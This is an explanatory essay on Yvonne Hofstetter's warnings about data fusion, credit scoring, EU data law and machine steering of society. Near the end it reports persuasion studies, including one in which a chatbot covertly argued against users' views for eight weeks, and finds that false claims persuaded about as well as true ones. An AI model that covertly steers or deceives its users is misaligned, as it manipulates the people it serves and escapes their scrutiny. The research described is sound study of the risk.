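# Yvonne Hofstetter's warnings about algorithms, AI and democracy

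## Hofstetter's career and the technology behind the warnings

Yvonne Hofstetter (born 1966) is a German lawyer, essayist and software entrepreneur. She has run companies that build artificial intelligence and has written three books in German about what such systems may do to a free society. *Sie wissen alles* (They Know Everything, 2014) argues that intelligent machines are intruding on private life and that citizens have to fight for their freedom. *Das Ende der Demokratie* (The End of Democracy, 2016) is about the use of algorithms to control and regulate society as a whole. *Der unsichtbare Krieg* (The Invisible War, 2019) is about digital conflict between states. The first two became bestsellers. In 2018 Hofstetter received the Theodor Heuss Prize, a German award for democratic commitment whose theme that year was "programmed freedom" (AlgorithmWatch, 2018).

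### From law to software

Hofstetter studied German law in Würzburg and then Swiss law in Zurich, according to The Org's *Yvonne Hofstetter*. She moved into software in 1999. European Forum Alpbach's *Yvonne Hofstetter* lists her later posts, including three years as product manager at EXE Technologies, an American company whose software optimised supply chains. From 2005 to 2009 she worked for VH Finance Technologies, evidently the Irish firm that Comma Press' *Yvonne Hofstetter* describes as a specialist in algorithmic currency trading, in which programs calculate when to buy and sell currencies. The early dates differ slightly between biographies. Deutsche Telekom's *Vita* has her working with learning machines (systems that improve at a task by training on data) from 1998.

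Teramark Technologies, the company Hofstetter led while writing the first two books, dates from 2009. GESDA's *Yvonne Hofstetter* credits her alone with founding it. The company named two co-founders, Hofstetter and the technologist Christian Brandlhuber, while Comma Press reports a management buyout during the financial crisis, in which managers bought the business they were running. These accounts can all be true. The company's *Our Mission* says that its core team had worked together for years and set up its own firm to choose its projects freely. The sources disagree about when she left. The Org, a directory of company staff, has her leaving in 2018, while Comma Press has her managing the firm until 2019. The later date is probably safer because it comes from a publisher's biography of its own author. At some point the company added "i. L." to its name, the German abbreviation for a firm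 in liquidation. Since 2020 Hofstetter has run the defence AI company 21strategies.

Teramark sold risk assessment for financial markets and optimisation software for industry. The company advertised that it did "not apply data fusion and optimization techniques to people."

### Three steps in an aircraft

On 11 November 2014 Hofstetter lectured in the Bavarian parliament, and the Academy for Political Education in Tutzing printed the text a year later. Hofstetter (2015), in *Die Macht der Algorithmen*, called "Big Data" a term that marketing managers had invented for collecting, processing, storing and reselling very large amounts of data. She said the underlying technology was old and came from the military, and gave the example of the AWACS, an aircraft that surveys airspace.

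An AWACS aircraft first collects data. Its radar emits radiation and detects what other aircraft reflect, while a passive sensor only receives signals. The crew adds civil flight plans, which exist on paper, and reports from intelligence officers. Engineers call such sources non-commensurable because a radar echo and a typed flight plan, for example, have no common measure. Computers then merge all this into a real-time picture of the airspace. According to Teramark Technologies' *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion For Governments*, software first cleans up each sensor's raw data, and a "fusion engine" then combines the results into information that no single source contained, such as that one of the objects is a fighter aircraft that is not cooperating with air traffic control.

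The third step is the control strategy, in which a machine computes what to do about the situation and, where possible, does it. Hofstetter gave the example of a system that has identified a Russian Sukhoi over Latvia. Somebody then has to decide under uncertainty whether to shoot it down or let it go, and she said machines are very good at such decisions. She estimated that industry had already solved the first step for consumer data and was working hard on the second. She thought things would become critical with the third.

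The aircraft illustrates the first two steps well but the third less well, because Hofstetter mentions human operators on board and gives no case in which a machine decided to fire. Her own trade provides better evidence for the control strategy. In the discussion after the lecture, she described systems that had been running in finance for ten years and calculated how many euros a currency dealer should buy and at what price, or placed the order automatically. She said that dealers who had worked this way never wanted to trade without the machine again, even if they knew the market very well. Hofstetter found that frightening, although she granted that the machine often made the better decision.

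### From the military to the consumer

Hofstetter says the end of the Cold War brought data fusion, a method for watching airspace, to the stock exchange. After 1989 the arms industry shrank and reorganised, and around 2000 European governments, including Germany's, brought much of it together in one group, EADS. By her account, many of the physicists who had worked on data fusion did not want to go along. They looked for an industry just as combative, found it in finance, and built the same systems there. She calls this the first wave of commercialisation. Her account is an insider's recollection with plausible dates, but she offers no figures for how many engineers moved to finance.

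The second wave targets consumers. Smartphones, networked cars, fitness bracelets and heating sensors replace the radar, and the fusion engine assembles a picture of a person. Among the customers, Hofstetter worries most about banks and insurers. In air surveillance, an aircraft that does not identify itself is called "non-cooperative". Hofstetter uses the same word for data that companies gather from people who have not volunteered it, for example when a stranger's camera glasses film someone in a café.

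Hofstetter does not think the technology is bad in itself. She showed the parliament a wheelchair from a university project in Lausanne that analyses a disabled person's brain activity so that they can steer it by thought. The user wears a cap of electrodes and thinks "left, left, left" until the chair's learning system has identified the matching pattern. After some tiring hours, the chair responds correctly.

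### A police database that had to forget

About fifteen years before the lecture, around 1999, Hofstetter's team built a network analysis for the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office. This was long before Teramark existed, so "our company" in her account must mean the people rather than the firm. A network analysis links people through shared addresses, contacts or prison terms. The police suspected that the drug trade was moving from one Bavarian city to another. The system combined data from many police stations and showed that the trade was instead passing from one ethnic group to another.

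Then a legal problem came up. Suppose A and B once served time together in Stadelheim, the Munich prison, and the system concludes, partly from that, that A may be a figure behind the drug trade. Years later the conviction expires, and the authorities must delete it from the federal register of criminal records. The police decided that they could not keep the conclusion either. Following that rule means knowing which records each conclusion rests on and tracing the chain every time a record lapses. The deletion system ended up larger and more expensive than the analysis it served.

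Hofstetter concluded from this project that public authorities had so far taken data protection fairly seriously, whereas banks now ran the same kind of analysis on Facebook data and nobody there talked about deletion. Her contrast rests on one project and on the word of someone involved in it, and a police system that sorts suspects by ethnicity is a questionable example of restraint. Teramark also held that data fusion should not touch individuals, yet the police system did exactly that. The difference between the good case and the bad one is whether the operator has a legal duty to delete data. Teramark more or less concedes this in its text for governments, where it accepts data fusion by states "under their strict laws".

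If ten records support a conclusion and one of them expires, it is unclear whether the conclusion still holds. Hofstetter does not say how the Bavarian system handled such cases.

### The 18,500 flash crashes

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell in milliseconds or less, often to profit from tiny differences in the price of the same share on different exchanges. Hofstetter presented this business as a blueprint for what the second wave might bring. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. She told the parliament that an American team had since found 18,500 flash crashes from 2006 onwards, all too fast for the human eye. They happened because algorithms interacted with one another.

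The number almost certainly goes back to the physicist Neil Johnson of the University of Miami, whose group published "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" in 2013. In an earlier paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011. To qualify as a crash, a share price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and lose more than 0.8 per cent, all within a second and a half. But the count also includes spikes, which are rises that meet the same thresholds. PBS's *Since 2006 the faster than human stock market has hidden 18000 spikes* also reported that the 2013 study covered both spikes and crashes. Johnson and colleagues found the two at similar rates, so the number of crashes must be nearer 9,000.

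Later counts also found roughly equal numbers of crashes and spikes. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) found 5,529 such events in 2007 and 2008, with spikes slightly more likely than crashes. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), by Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, examined 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014, the year of the lecture, including 282 crashes, and 1,461 in 2021, including 811 crashes. The lecture's figure is therefore about double the number of crashes. The label is also misleading, because these events hit single shares for a moment, and a listener who had just heard about May 2010 would have pictured thousands of market-wide collapses.

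Whether machines cause these events is a separate dispute, but a serious theory supported Hofstetter's view that they do. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the sizes of events lasting longer than about a second follow one statistical pattern, while shorter events do not follow it. A person needs roughly a second to notice something and react. Their model explains the difference by how many traders use the same strategy. Each of *N* traders watches the last *m* price movements and picks one of 2ᵐ⁺¹ strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, traders rarely choose the same one, and price swings grow only with the square root of *N*. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they look at little history, and *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 100 programs will average about six per strategy. Programs using the same strategy then trade the same way without coordinating,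 and the swings grow in proportion to *N*. The model gives a fairly exact account of algorithms getting caught up in one another.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, instead blamed the fragmentation of trading across many exchanges and an American rule, Regulation NMS, which protects only the best price on each exchange. An order large enough to use up that best price can then be filled at worse prices on the same exchange. Hofstetter had also said that a regulation set off the rush for speed. She didn't name it, but she probably meant Regulation NMS. Johnson and colleagues doubted that a faulty rule was the cause, because spikes were as common as crashes. That is evidence against a rule that applies only to falling prices, but not against Regulation NMS, which applies whether prices rise or fall.

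More recent research gives machines an even smaller role. The 2017 study found that single large orders played a major role, so high-frequency traders need not be responsible. Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widens before an event begins. Traders cancel their standing offers, the market thins out, and the next sizeable order makes the price jump. Humans can cancel offers too, not only programs. Henrichs and colleagues do not exclude other mechanisms, and they lacked the full record of orders that might settle the matter, but thin trading now looks like the better-supported explanation for many of these events.

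Hofstetter's wider point about finance holds up better than her number. She said that algorithms accounted for 80 per cent of trading on American exchanges and predicted that algorithmic trading would keep spreading because the exchanges earn money from it. Henrichs and colleagues cite 92 per cent for 2019. She gave no figures for her claim that high-frequency traders' profits come out of ordinary people's pensions. She also presented one strange price curve as proof of deliberate manipulation. Johnson, who had the data, told PBS only that the events might be lucky breaks for an algorithm or a new kind of insider trading.

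### Dignity, data and the debate after Snowden

Hofstetter's case against the second wave is fundamentally legal. It starts from human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. She traces the idea to Christianity and Kant, and takes it to mean that a human being is more than a machine. She regards dignity as the root of all the freedoms in question, including privacy. In her view, a system that measures and classifies people and then acts on the result treats them like objects in an airspace. She argued that American law starts from liberty instead, and that American devices bring this approach to their European users.

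The second concept is informational self-determination, the right to decide how one's own personal data is used. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal justice minister who shared the platform that evening, recalled that it arose from a census the West German government planned in the early 1980s. The questions would seem harmless today, but many people feared that the state would permanently tie them to a personal number. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which recognised the new right in 1983 to protect them against the state. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger insisted that it must now also protect them against companies, and Hofstetter's whole argument depends on that extension.

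The question had become urgent in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence agency NSA, revealed how much telephone and internet data the agency was collecting around the world. Germans had already been through disputes over the census and over police bugging of private homes, the second of which had led Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger to resign as minister in 1996. She estimated that after such scandals more than 35 per cent of citizens wanted stronger data protection, which was still not a majority. By late 2014 the argument was shifting from intelligence services to companies. Hofstetter pointed out that the NSA gets its data from Google and Facebook, and that power had therefore moved to whoever held the data first.

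Markus Blume, a member of the Bavarian parliament for the governing conservative CSU, called Hofstetter's lecture almost a little dangerous. He admitted that he feared Google perhaps more than the NSA, but he thought fear was a poor basis for decisions. He said that StudiVZ, a German social network, had gone bankrupt despite meeting every data protection rule, and that the electronic health card was useless because privacy law let it store almost nothing, while people willingly sent their heart rate data to America. Meanwhile, the Bavarian blood donation service had compared tens of thousands of samples, with the donors' consent, and learned to detect type 2 diabetes much earlier. Hofstetter replied that she wanted better technology rather than less of it. For example, a heating sensor could process its readings locally and send out only a control signal, so nobody outside would learn who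 was in the bedroom, though she added that it would cost more than the standard product.

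## Personal data and self-determination in "Sie wissen alles" (2014)

The heating sensor in the bedroom also appears in *Landeszentrale vor Ort*, a leaflet by the state agency Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Nordrhein-Westfalen for Hofstetter's reading tour with *Sie wissen alles* in October 2015. Its summary of the book describes a self-learning thermostat that sends the energy supplier data on whether anyone is at home and active, and a new car that records how its owner drives and passes this on, for instance to the insurer. Hofstetter's argument is about what companies can do when they combine such data, which look trivial one at a time.

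### How a keystroke becomes a price

People post family pictures, write emails that their provider can read, and shop at sites such as the fashion retailer Zalando. According to Hofstetter, 40 other organisations listen in there. Less and less of this is voluntary, and she doubted that existing law would help. German criminal law forbids recording people's private words without permission, but she asked how anyone would enforce that once half the country wore camera glasses.

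Companies then merge the traces into dossiers. Hofstetter named the American data broker Acxiom, which she said had compiled files on 700 million people. Other firms calculate scores from such files. Someone who often hits the delete key while filling in an online form may be poorly educated, and so a bad credit risk. Someone who makes many long internet calls may be depressed, which also affects the rating. Hofstetter told the parliament that this was really happening, but she named no lender that used either signal.

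People who leave no traces pay more, because the insurer assumes they are hiding something or living dangerously. Economists can explain this without assuming ill will. Suppose four drivers cost an insurer 100, 200, 300 and 400 euros a year, and it cannot tell them apart, so each pays 250. The safest driver gains by handing over driving data and paying 100. The average cost of the other three is now 300, so the next safest gains by doing the same, and so on until only the most dangerous driver has kept the data private. A careful driver who refuses on principle to hand over data shares a pool with the dangerous ones and helps cover their costs.

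Hofstetter's final argument is political: whoever holds both the personal data and the learning machines to evaluate them gains power, and the state has neither. In 2014 Google bought three British companies that worked on learning machines, two of them with German co-founders. She also cited people in Silicon Valley who call democracy an outdated technology. The one she quoted by name in 2015 ran the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea and hardly represents Google's views.

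### The colleague without a Facebook profile

In the lecture, Hofstetter illustrated the penalty for staying off social media with the case of a colleague who had taken a job in the United States and needed health insurance. He came from the military sector, where people deliberately leave few traces online. The insurer asked for his Facebook profile or something similar, and when he had neither, it added 15 per cent to his premium. About three years later, in her column *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch*, Hofstetter generalised the story, writing that anyone in the United States without a Facebook profile or something comparable pays 15 per cent more. The column has footnotes for its claims about Airbnb and students' career plans, but none for this claim.

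The general version is almost certainly wrong. Since January 2014 the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform, has let insurers vary the price of an ordinary individual policy only by age, tobacco use, family size and where the buyer lives. The colleague may have bought his policy earlier, or bought one that these rules don't cover, so the original story could still be true.

A better case is the British insurer Admiral, which in 2016 planned to give first-time drivers a discount if their Facebook posts suggested a careful character. Facebook blocked the scheme just before its launch.

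Hofstetter also told the story of Ben Bernanke, who had run the American central bank until early 2014 and could not refinance his house a few months later. The bank objected that he had given up his job and now lived on books and lectures. Lenders have long asked about income, and they don't need an algorithm that reads keystrokes to do so. The anecdote better supports the point she drew from it, that Bernanke, unlike other applicants, knows whom to call at a bank.

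### Are all data credit data?

The slogan "all data are credit data" came from the founder of ZestFinance, who had an interest in saying so because his company sold credit scores. Hofstetter had read it in a newspaper and agreed with it.

The best test is probably "On the Rise of FinTechs: Credit Scoring Using Digital Footprints", which Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg, Ana Gombović and Manju Puri published in 2020. They studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. Customers paid by invoice after delivery, so the shop was in effect giving them a short-term loan. For each order, the researchers had a credit bureau score and a few traces that any website can see, such as the device type, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer had mistyped the email address. They then checked which customers failed to pay.

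They measured accuracy as the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The bureau score reached 68.3 per cent, the digital traces 69.6, and a model using both 73.6. The traces therefore predicted default about as well as the bureau score and added information it did not contain. The traces also worked for customers the bureau had too little data to score, a benefit Hofstetter did not consider, since some of these customers might otherwise get no credit at all.

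After this study, her point about the delete key no longer sounds absurd. About 5 per cent of customers who mistyped their email address defaulted, compared with roughly 1 per cent of the rest. But a shop that refused everyone who made this mistake would turn away about 95 customers who would have paid for every five bad debts it avoided. The study covers small debts at one shop and used no Facebook data, so it supports the claim that "surprisingly many data are credit data" but doesn't show whether such data predict mortgage defaults or whether friendships predict creditworthiness.

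### Persons and things

In March 2015 the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* published an issue titled *Big Data* (2015), by Morozov, Stöcker and colleagues. Hofstetter's contribution, "Big Data und die Macht des Marktes" (Big Data and the Power of the Market), argues that more than privacy is at stake. In her view, European law distinguishes persons, who have rights, from things, which do not, and steering people by machine treats them as things. Neither better security nor consent would solve this. Hofstetter took the increasingly common remark "if it's useful to me, they can have all my data" as a sign that people were losing their sense of dignity.

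She relied on a 1969 ruling in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not register and catalogue a human being's "whole personality", even in an anonymous survey, because this would treat a person like an object. The quotation is accurate, but the court upheld the survey in question, a sample census that asked about holiday trips. Data collection would have to be very extensive to reach the limit the court described. A dossier combining data from someone's car, heating, emails and purchases comes much closer to that limit than a furniture shop's record of ten facts about an order.

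The essay is weaker on America. Hofstetter contrasts European dignity with an American belief in free trade, which she traces to Calvinism and pragmatism. She summarizes pragmatism as the view that whatever is useful is good, and whatever is financially useful is best. But Charles Peirce and William James, whom she cites as its founders, were writing about meaning and truth. It is fair to say that American firms traded in credit data long before Big Data, arguing that this got consumers their loans faster.

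Hofstetter told the parliament that people control how they present themselves in public, while in private they can behave differently and try things out. She argued that a democracy needs this private sphere because its variety of opinions has to develop somewhere. The writer Evgeny Morozov made a similar argument in the same journal issue. He thinks privacy protects the person someone might still become, as well as their secrets, so people who say they have "nothing to hide" ought to say "I have nothing to want" instead. The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger added that students, trade unionists and activists may decide to keep quiet if they expect their words to resurface years later.

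### What the law says now

In 2014 the European Union was still negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Hofstetter wanted the regulation, partly because companies then faced 28 different national laws. Article 22 of the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. For years SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, could argue that it made no such decisions because it only supplied a score and the bank decided.

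On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that defence. A bank had refused a woman a loan after a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not explain the calculation in detail because it was a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is then lawful only under an exception, such as explicit consent or a specific law, and the person affected must have safeguards. Where the exception is consent or a contract, those safeguards include the right to have a human look at the case.

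On the same day, the court also ruled on deletion. Germany's public insolvency register erased the record of a discharged debtor after six months, while SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. The judges found the longer retention unlawful, which meant a private firm had to delete data. Hofstetter had complained that such firms, unlike the Bavarian police, never talked about deletion.

Newer rules match her examples more closely. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars the use of social networks as a source for credit checks. The AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and states since February 2025. The ban covers ratings of people's behaviour or character over time that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. It might well apply to a health insurer that gave someone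 a lower rating because of their Facebook posts.

Ordinary credit scoring remains legal. The AI Act classes it as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and therefore requires good data, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Car insurance is not classed as high-risk, so data protection law still largely governs cars that send data about their drivers.

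### Fifty-six dollars a year

Hofstetter compared the data economy with the early factories. Factory workers contributed their labour and lived in misery until the state intervened. Today people contribute data, and she asked why they aren't oil sheikhs if everyone calls data the new oil. She demanded a right to something in return, for instance micropayments, an idea she shared with the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

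Users would receive little even if Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave them all its revenue. The company took in about 201 billion dollars in 2025, and about 3.58 billion people a day were using its apps at the end of that year. Split equally, that revenue would give each person 56 dollars a year, or 15 cents a day, and leave nothing for servers or staff. Meta's profit of about 60 billion dollars would give each of them 17 dollars for the year.

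Kant, whom Hofstetter herself treats as an authority, also provides grounds for objecting in principle to putting a price on personal data. He wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity, and that whatever has a price can be replaced by something else. If personal data belong to a person's dignity, setting a price for them accepts the companies' view that they can be traded. The European Data Protection Supervisor argued along these lines in 2017, saying that a market for personal data may exist, as one does for human organs, but that legislators should not endorse it. The journalist Christian Stöcker, writing alongside Hofstetter in 2015, cited a study for the German economics ministry that already described consent as a kind of merchandise and left open whether people who trade it away are still consenting freely.

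Paying people for their data also conflicts with another of Hofstetter's demands, negative freedom, which is the right to stay out of digital services without a penalty. A premium of 100 dollars with a 15 per cent surcharge for people without a profile is the same as a premium of 115 dollars with a 13 per cent discount for people who have one. Any payment for data is therefore a charge on those who keep theirs. Hofstetter saw this danger in insurance but did not apply the same reasoning to micropayments. She mentioned young journalists who would happily open a Facebook account for a cheaper insurance policy, and warned that the harm would come later, as it had in American health care, where insurers had picked the healthy and left society to pay for the rest.

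In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram or pay 9.99 euros a month to use them without it. The subscription came to about 120 euros a year, far more than Meta earned from the average user. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros because users had no free option that relied on less of their data. The Commission thus defended something close to negative freedom without paying users for their data.

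Hofstetter's call for control over personal data has been met more fully than her call for payment. She wanted companies to disclose what they plan to do with the data, where and how long they store it, what they conclude from it and to whom they sell it. The General Data Protection Regulation covers most of these disclosures, but it is least clear about the conclusions companies draw.

Her most expensive demand was a European infrastructure with basic rights built in: phones that don't reveal where their owner is, email that nobody else reads, and software agents that monitor which data leave a device. She knew that Europe was unlikely to build it. By her figures, German politicians were discussing 100 million euros for IT security over five years, while Google spent eight billion a year on research, about 400 times as much a year. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, called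 a European Google an illusion, since the European Commission had put the cost of catching up with the United States at between 500 billion and a trillion euros. He preferred to shape the market with strict common standards and to let data protection authorities impose fines like those in competition law. Europe has mostly taken the approach Petri preferred. He also disliked Hofstetter's advice to skip the search engine and build an "answer engine", because he thought a machine that gives people their answers was poorly suited to protecting their self-determination.

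### "German Angst" and the premature babies

After the lecture, the moderator Ursula Münch asked whether one could call Hofstetter paranoid. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, the former justice minister, said no. She thought Hofstetter had shown very drastically what technology could do, mixed with glimpses of the future, "for not everything is reality". That criticism is fair, because the lecture moves from Acxiom's files to the depressed caller without any change of tone. For Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, the test was whether people could still choose, by opting in or out. Carsten Trinitis, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, said Hofstetter had not dramatised anything and called her scenarios quite realistic.

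Münch had also mentioned critics who dismissed the debate as "German Angst", a supposed national habit of fearing new things. Hofstetter heard the same tone from Angela Merkel, then chancellor, who, by Hofstetter's account, wanted the worriers to step aside after Germany had missed out on genetic engineering and fracking. Blaming "German Angst" is a weak argument, because it explains why Germans might believe a warning too readily but does not show that the warning is false. Lanier and Morozov, who are not German, worried about much the same things.

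Mayer-Schönberger's case for Big Data is much stronger because it is about knowledge. Researchers used to have only small samples and could test only the hypotheses they had thought of beforehand. With nearly all the data on a subject, they can let a computer try millions. His best example is a team in Toronto that found patterns in the vital signs of premature babies which point to an infection many hours before the first symptoms. The doctors don't know the cause, but they can give the medicine in time. Some babies will get it unnecessarily, but the side effects are relatively mild.

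A loan is different because a wrong prediction harms an applicant who would have repaid it. Mayer-Schönberger made a similar distinction. He warned against holding people responsible for actions predicted from correlations, and asked whether insurers would still cover a driver whom an algorithm had judged dangerous before the driving test. He also described how Google's flu forecast, based on search queries, badly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012 because people's search habits had changed and Google had not updated the model. Credit scores based on typing habits could become inaccurate in the same way, and faster, since applicants have a reason to change their habits once they know what counts. His remedies included binding legal limits, possibly new basic rights and new supervisory bodies, but he complained that politicians did not yet understand the problem well enough to create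 them.

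## Government by machine in "Das Ende der Demokratie" (2016)

In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, Hofstetter imagined a machine doing the job of politicians. She published the book in autumn 2016 and dedicated it to the European Parliament. Her earlier book, *Sie wissen alles*, had described what companies infer about individual customers, and she now asked what would happen if someone applied the same methods to a whole society.

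### An artificial politician called Ai

Much of the book reads like a novel, although Hofstetter insists in the preface that every character, even the AI, comes from real life. Two scientists train a machine to find out whether machine intelligence and democracy are compatible, and they discuss what a machine would need to know to make policy. One of them, Scott, calls the machine Ai, which is both the abbreviation for artificial intelligence and a Japanese woman's name meaning "love". It is a two-metre rack of processors in a chilled laboratory, and Scott is glad it cannot get out.

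Scott means well. He hopes Ai can protect Europe's free societies from a political accident, and he expects its advice to be free of ideology and lobbying. A retired finance minister says politicians cannot be automated because they often decide by gut feeling. Scott dismisses this as a layman's reflex. He argues that machines have already improved on human decisions, which would have been impossible if intuition protected people from automation. This answers only half of the objection, because a machine that trades currencies has an undisputed goal, profit, whereas much of politics is arguing about what the goal should be.

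Ai works through the steps of data fusion, with a forecast added before the decision. Hofstetter uses hurricanes to explain the measuring. Researchers fly into the storm and drop sensors into the wall of cloud around its eye. Computers turn the readings into a forecast, radio and television spread the warning, and people on the American east coast secure their houses or leave. The data have no effect on the storm but steer the residents for their own good. In society, smartphones serve as the sensors, and Hofstetter calls them measuring devices that can also make phone calls.

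For the forecast, Scott needs a model of how society behaves, so he turns to complexity science, which studies how epidemics, market movements or shifts of opinion arise from many people reacting to one another. He simulates a free democratic society in which Ai can learn to influence the simulated citizens. Once trained, Ai could make political decisions or merely propose them to whoever governs.

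The later chapters simulate crises of the kind that Scott wants Ai to prevent. In the simulations set in 2018, France leaves the eurozone and introduces permanent border controls, while a simulation of 2025 combines high productivity with fewer jobs. These scenarios show what might follow from certain assumptions, so France's continued use of the euro doesn't count against Hofstetter. She doesn't deserve much credit for the border controls either, because France had already reintroduced them in November 2015.

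### Steering by feedback

Hofstetter calls cybernetics "the science of manipulation" in one of the book's chapter headings. That description is harsh, because cybernetics is the study of control by feedback and also covers thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures something, compares the result with a target, acts on the difference and measures again.

Nudging means arranging options so that people tend to choose one of them, while they remain free to choose another. For example, an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension scheme unless they object. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the word popular with their book *Nudge* (2008).

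Suppose a health ministry wants 70 per cent of adults to have a flu vaccination, and only 50 per cent have had one. To match the 20-point gap, a program books appointments for 20 per cent of all adults, all of them unvaccinated, and lets them cancel with one click. Half of them go, which brings the rate to 60 per cent. The program then books appointments for another 10 per cent to match the remaining gap, half of them go, and the rate reaches 65 per cent. Each round halves the gap. Nobody has to go, and the program works without information about why people do or don't. If more people start cancelling, the gap closes more slowly and the program keeps booking.

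### Who sets the target

Hofstetter's objection is about who chose the 70 per cent, though most people would probably forgive this ministry. She writes that the big technology companies want to predict their users' behaviour and steer consumers all over the world, but consumers are also citizens with rights. Whoever steers them "top down" does so without asking them, even if the result is good.

Citizens in a democracy choose the government's direction and can dismiss the government, but in a control loop they are what the controller regulates, like the air in a heated room. The problem gets worse if the machine regulates political opinion, because citizens then judge the government using opinions it has helped to produce. Many would not know this was happening. By Hofstetter's figures, 92 per cent of Germans had never heard of Big Data in the summer of 2015.

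Hofstetter distinguishes a consumer's freedom to choose products from a citizen's freedom, which she says also needs protection against companies. This is her answer to defenders of Silicon Valley, who say that people have never had so much choice. The book opens with a passage by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described bureaucracy as rule by nobody and considered it the most tyrannical form of government because nobody is left to answer for what is happening.

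If the argument covers all steering from above, it also condemns legitimate policies. Governments steer people with tobacco taxes and speed bumps, and a parliament is entitled to introduce automatic pension enrolment by public vote. The hurricane warning is harmless for similar reasons, since residents know who is warning them, can ignore the warning, and already want to survive. Hofstetter's case is strongest where people cannot see the steering or cannot remove those responsible for it.

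She had argued along these lines a year earlier with eight co-authors, among them the physicist Dirk Helbing, the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Their "Digital Manifesto", which the magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* published in December 2015, warned against "big nudging", the combination of nudging with masses of personal data. It also argued that even a well-meaning government often doesn't know what to aim for. Health insurers, for instance, might hand out fitness bracelets to reduce heart disease and end up paying for more hip operations. The nine wanted decentralised information systems and filters that users control.

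Helbing was a surprising ally because he had led FuturICT, a plan to simulate the whole world on computers. The plan lost a competition for a very large European research grant in 2013. Hofstetter mentions scientists who want such a simulation as a basis for "correct" political decisions (her quotation marks).

### Can a machine change voters' minds?

Scott has no doubt that Ai can learn to influence a society. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

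AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the control chat. Randomly recruited laypeople managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. Most of them came back to train against the same AI, but still reached only 9.7 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give away part of a one-pound bonus. AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

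The AI won mainly by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation very closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

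This is quite different from the hidden influence that Hofstetter fears. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chats mostly look like persuasion by this definition. But participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and being given reasons offers little protection if nobody can check them.

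In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to Hofstetter's fear. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

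The covert chatbot could argue its position only when its topic came up, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of such persuasion outside experiments and found none.

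A single percentage point can still matter in a close vote. Suppose half the electorate opposes a measure, all the opponents use the same covert chatbot, and it persuades one in a hundred of them. Half a per cent of the votes then change sides, which moves the margin by one point. In the German election of 2002, the Social Democrats finished about 6,000 votes ahead of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party. But few manipulators control a chatbot that everybody uses, and an effect of this size is hard to distinguish from no effect in an experiment with three groups of about a thousand people.

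Campaigns can start a conversation with voters rather than wait for a topic to come up. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were trying out AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. Open persuasion of this kind is currently a more realistic danger than a secret program, and it is much harder to forbid because campaigns exist to persuade voters.

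### A minister called Diella

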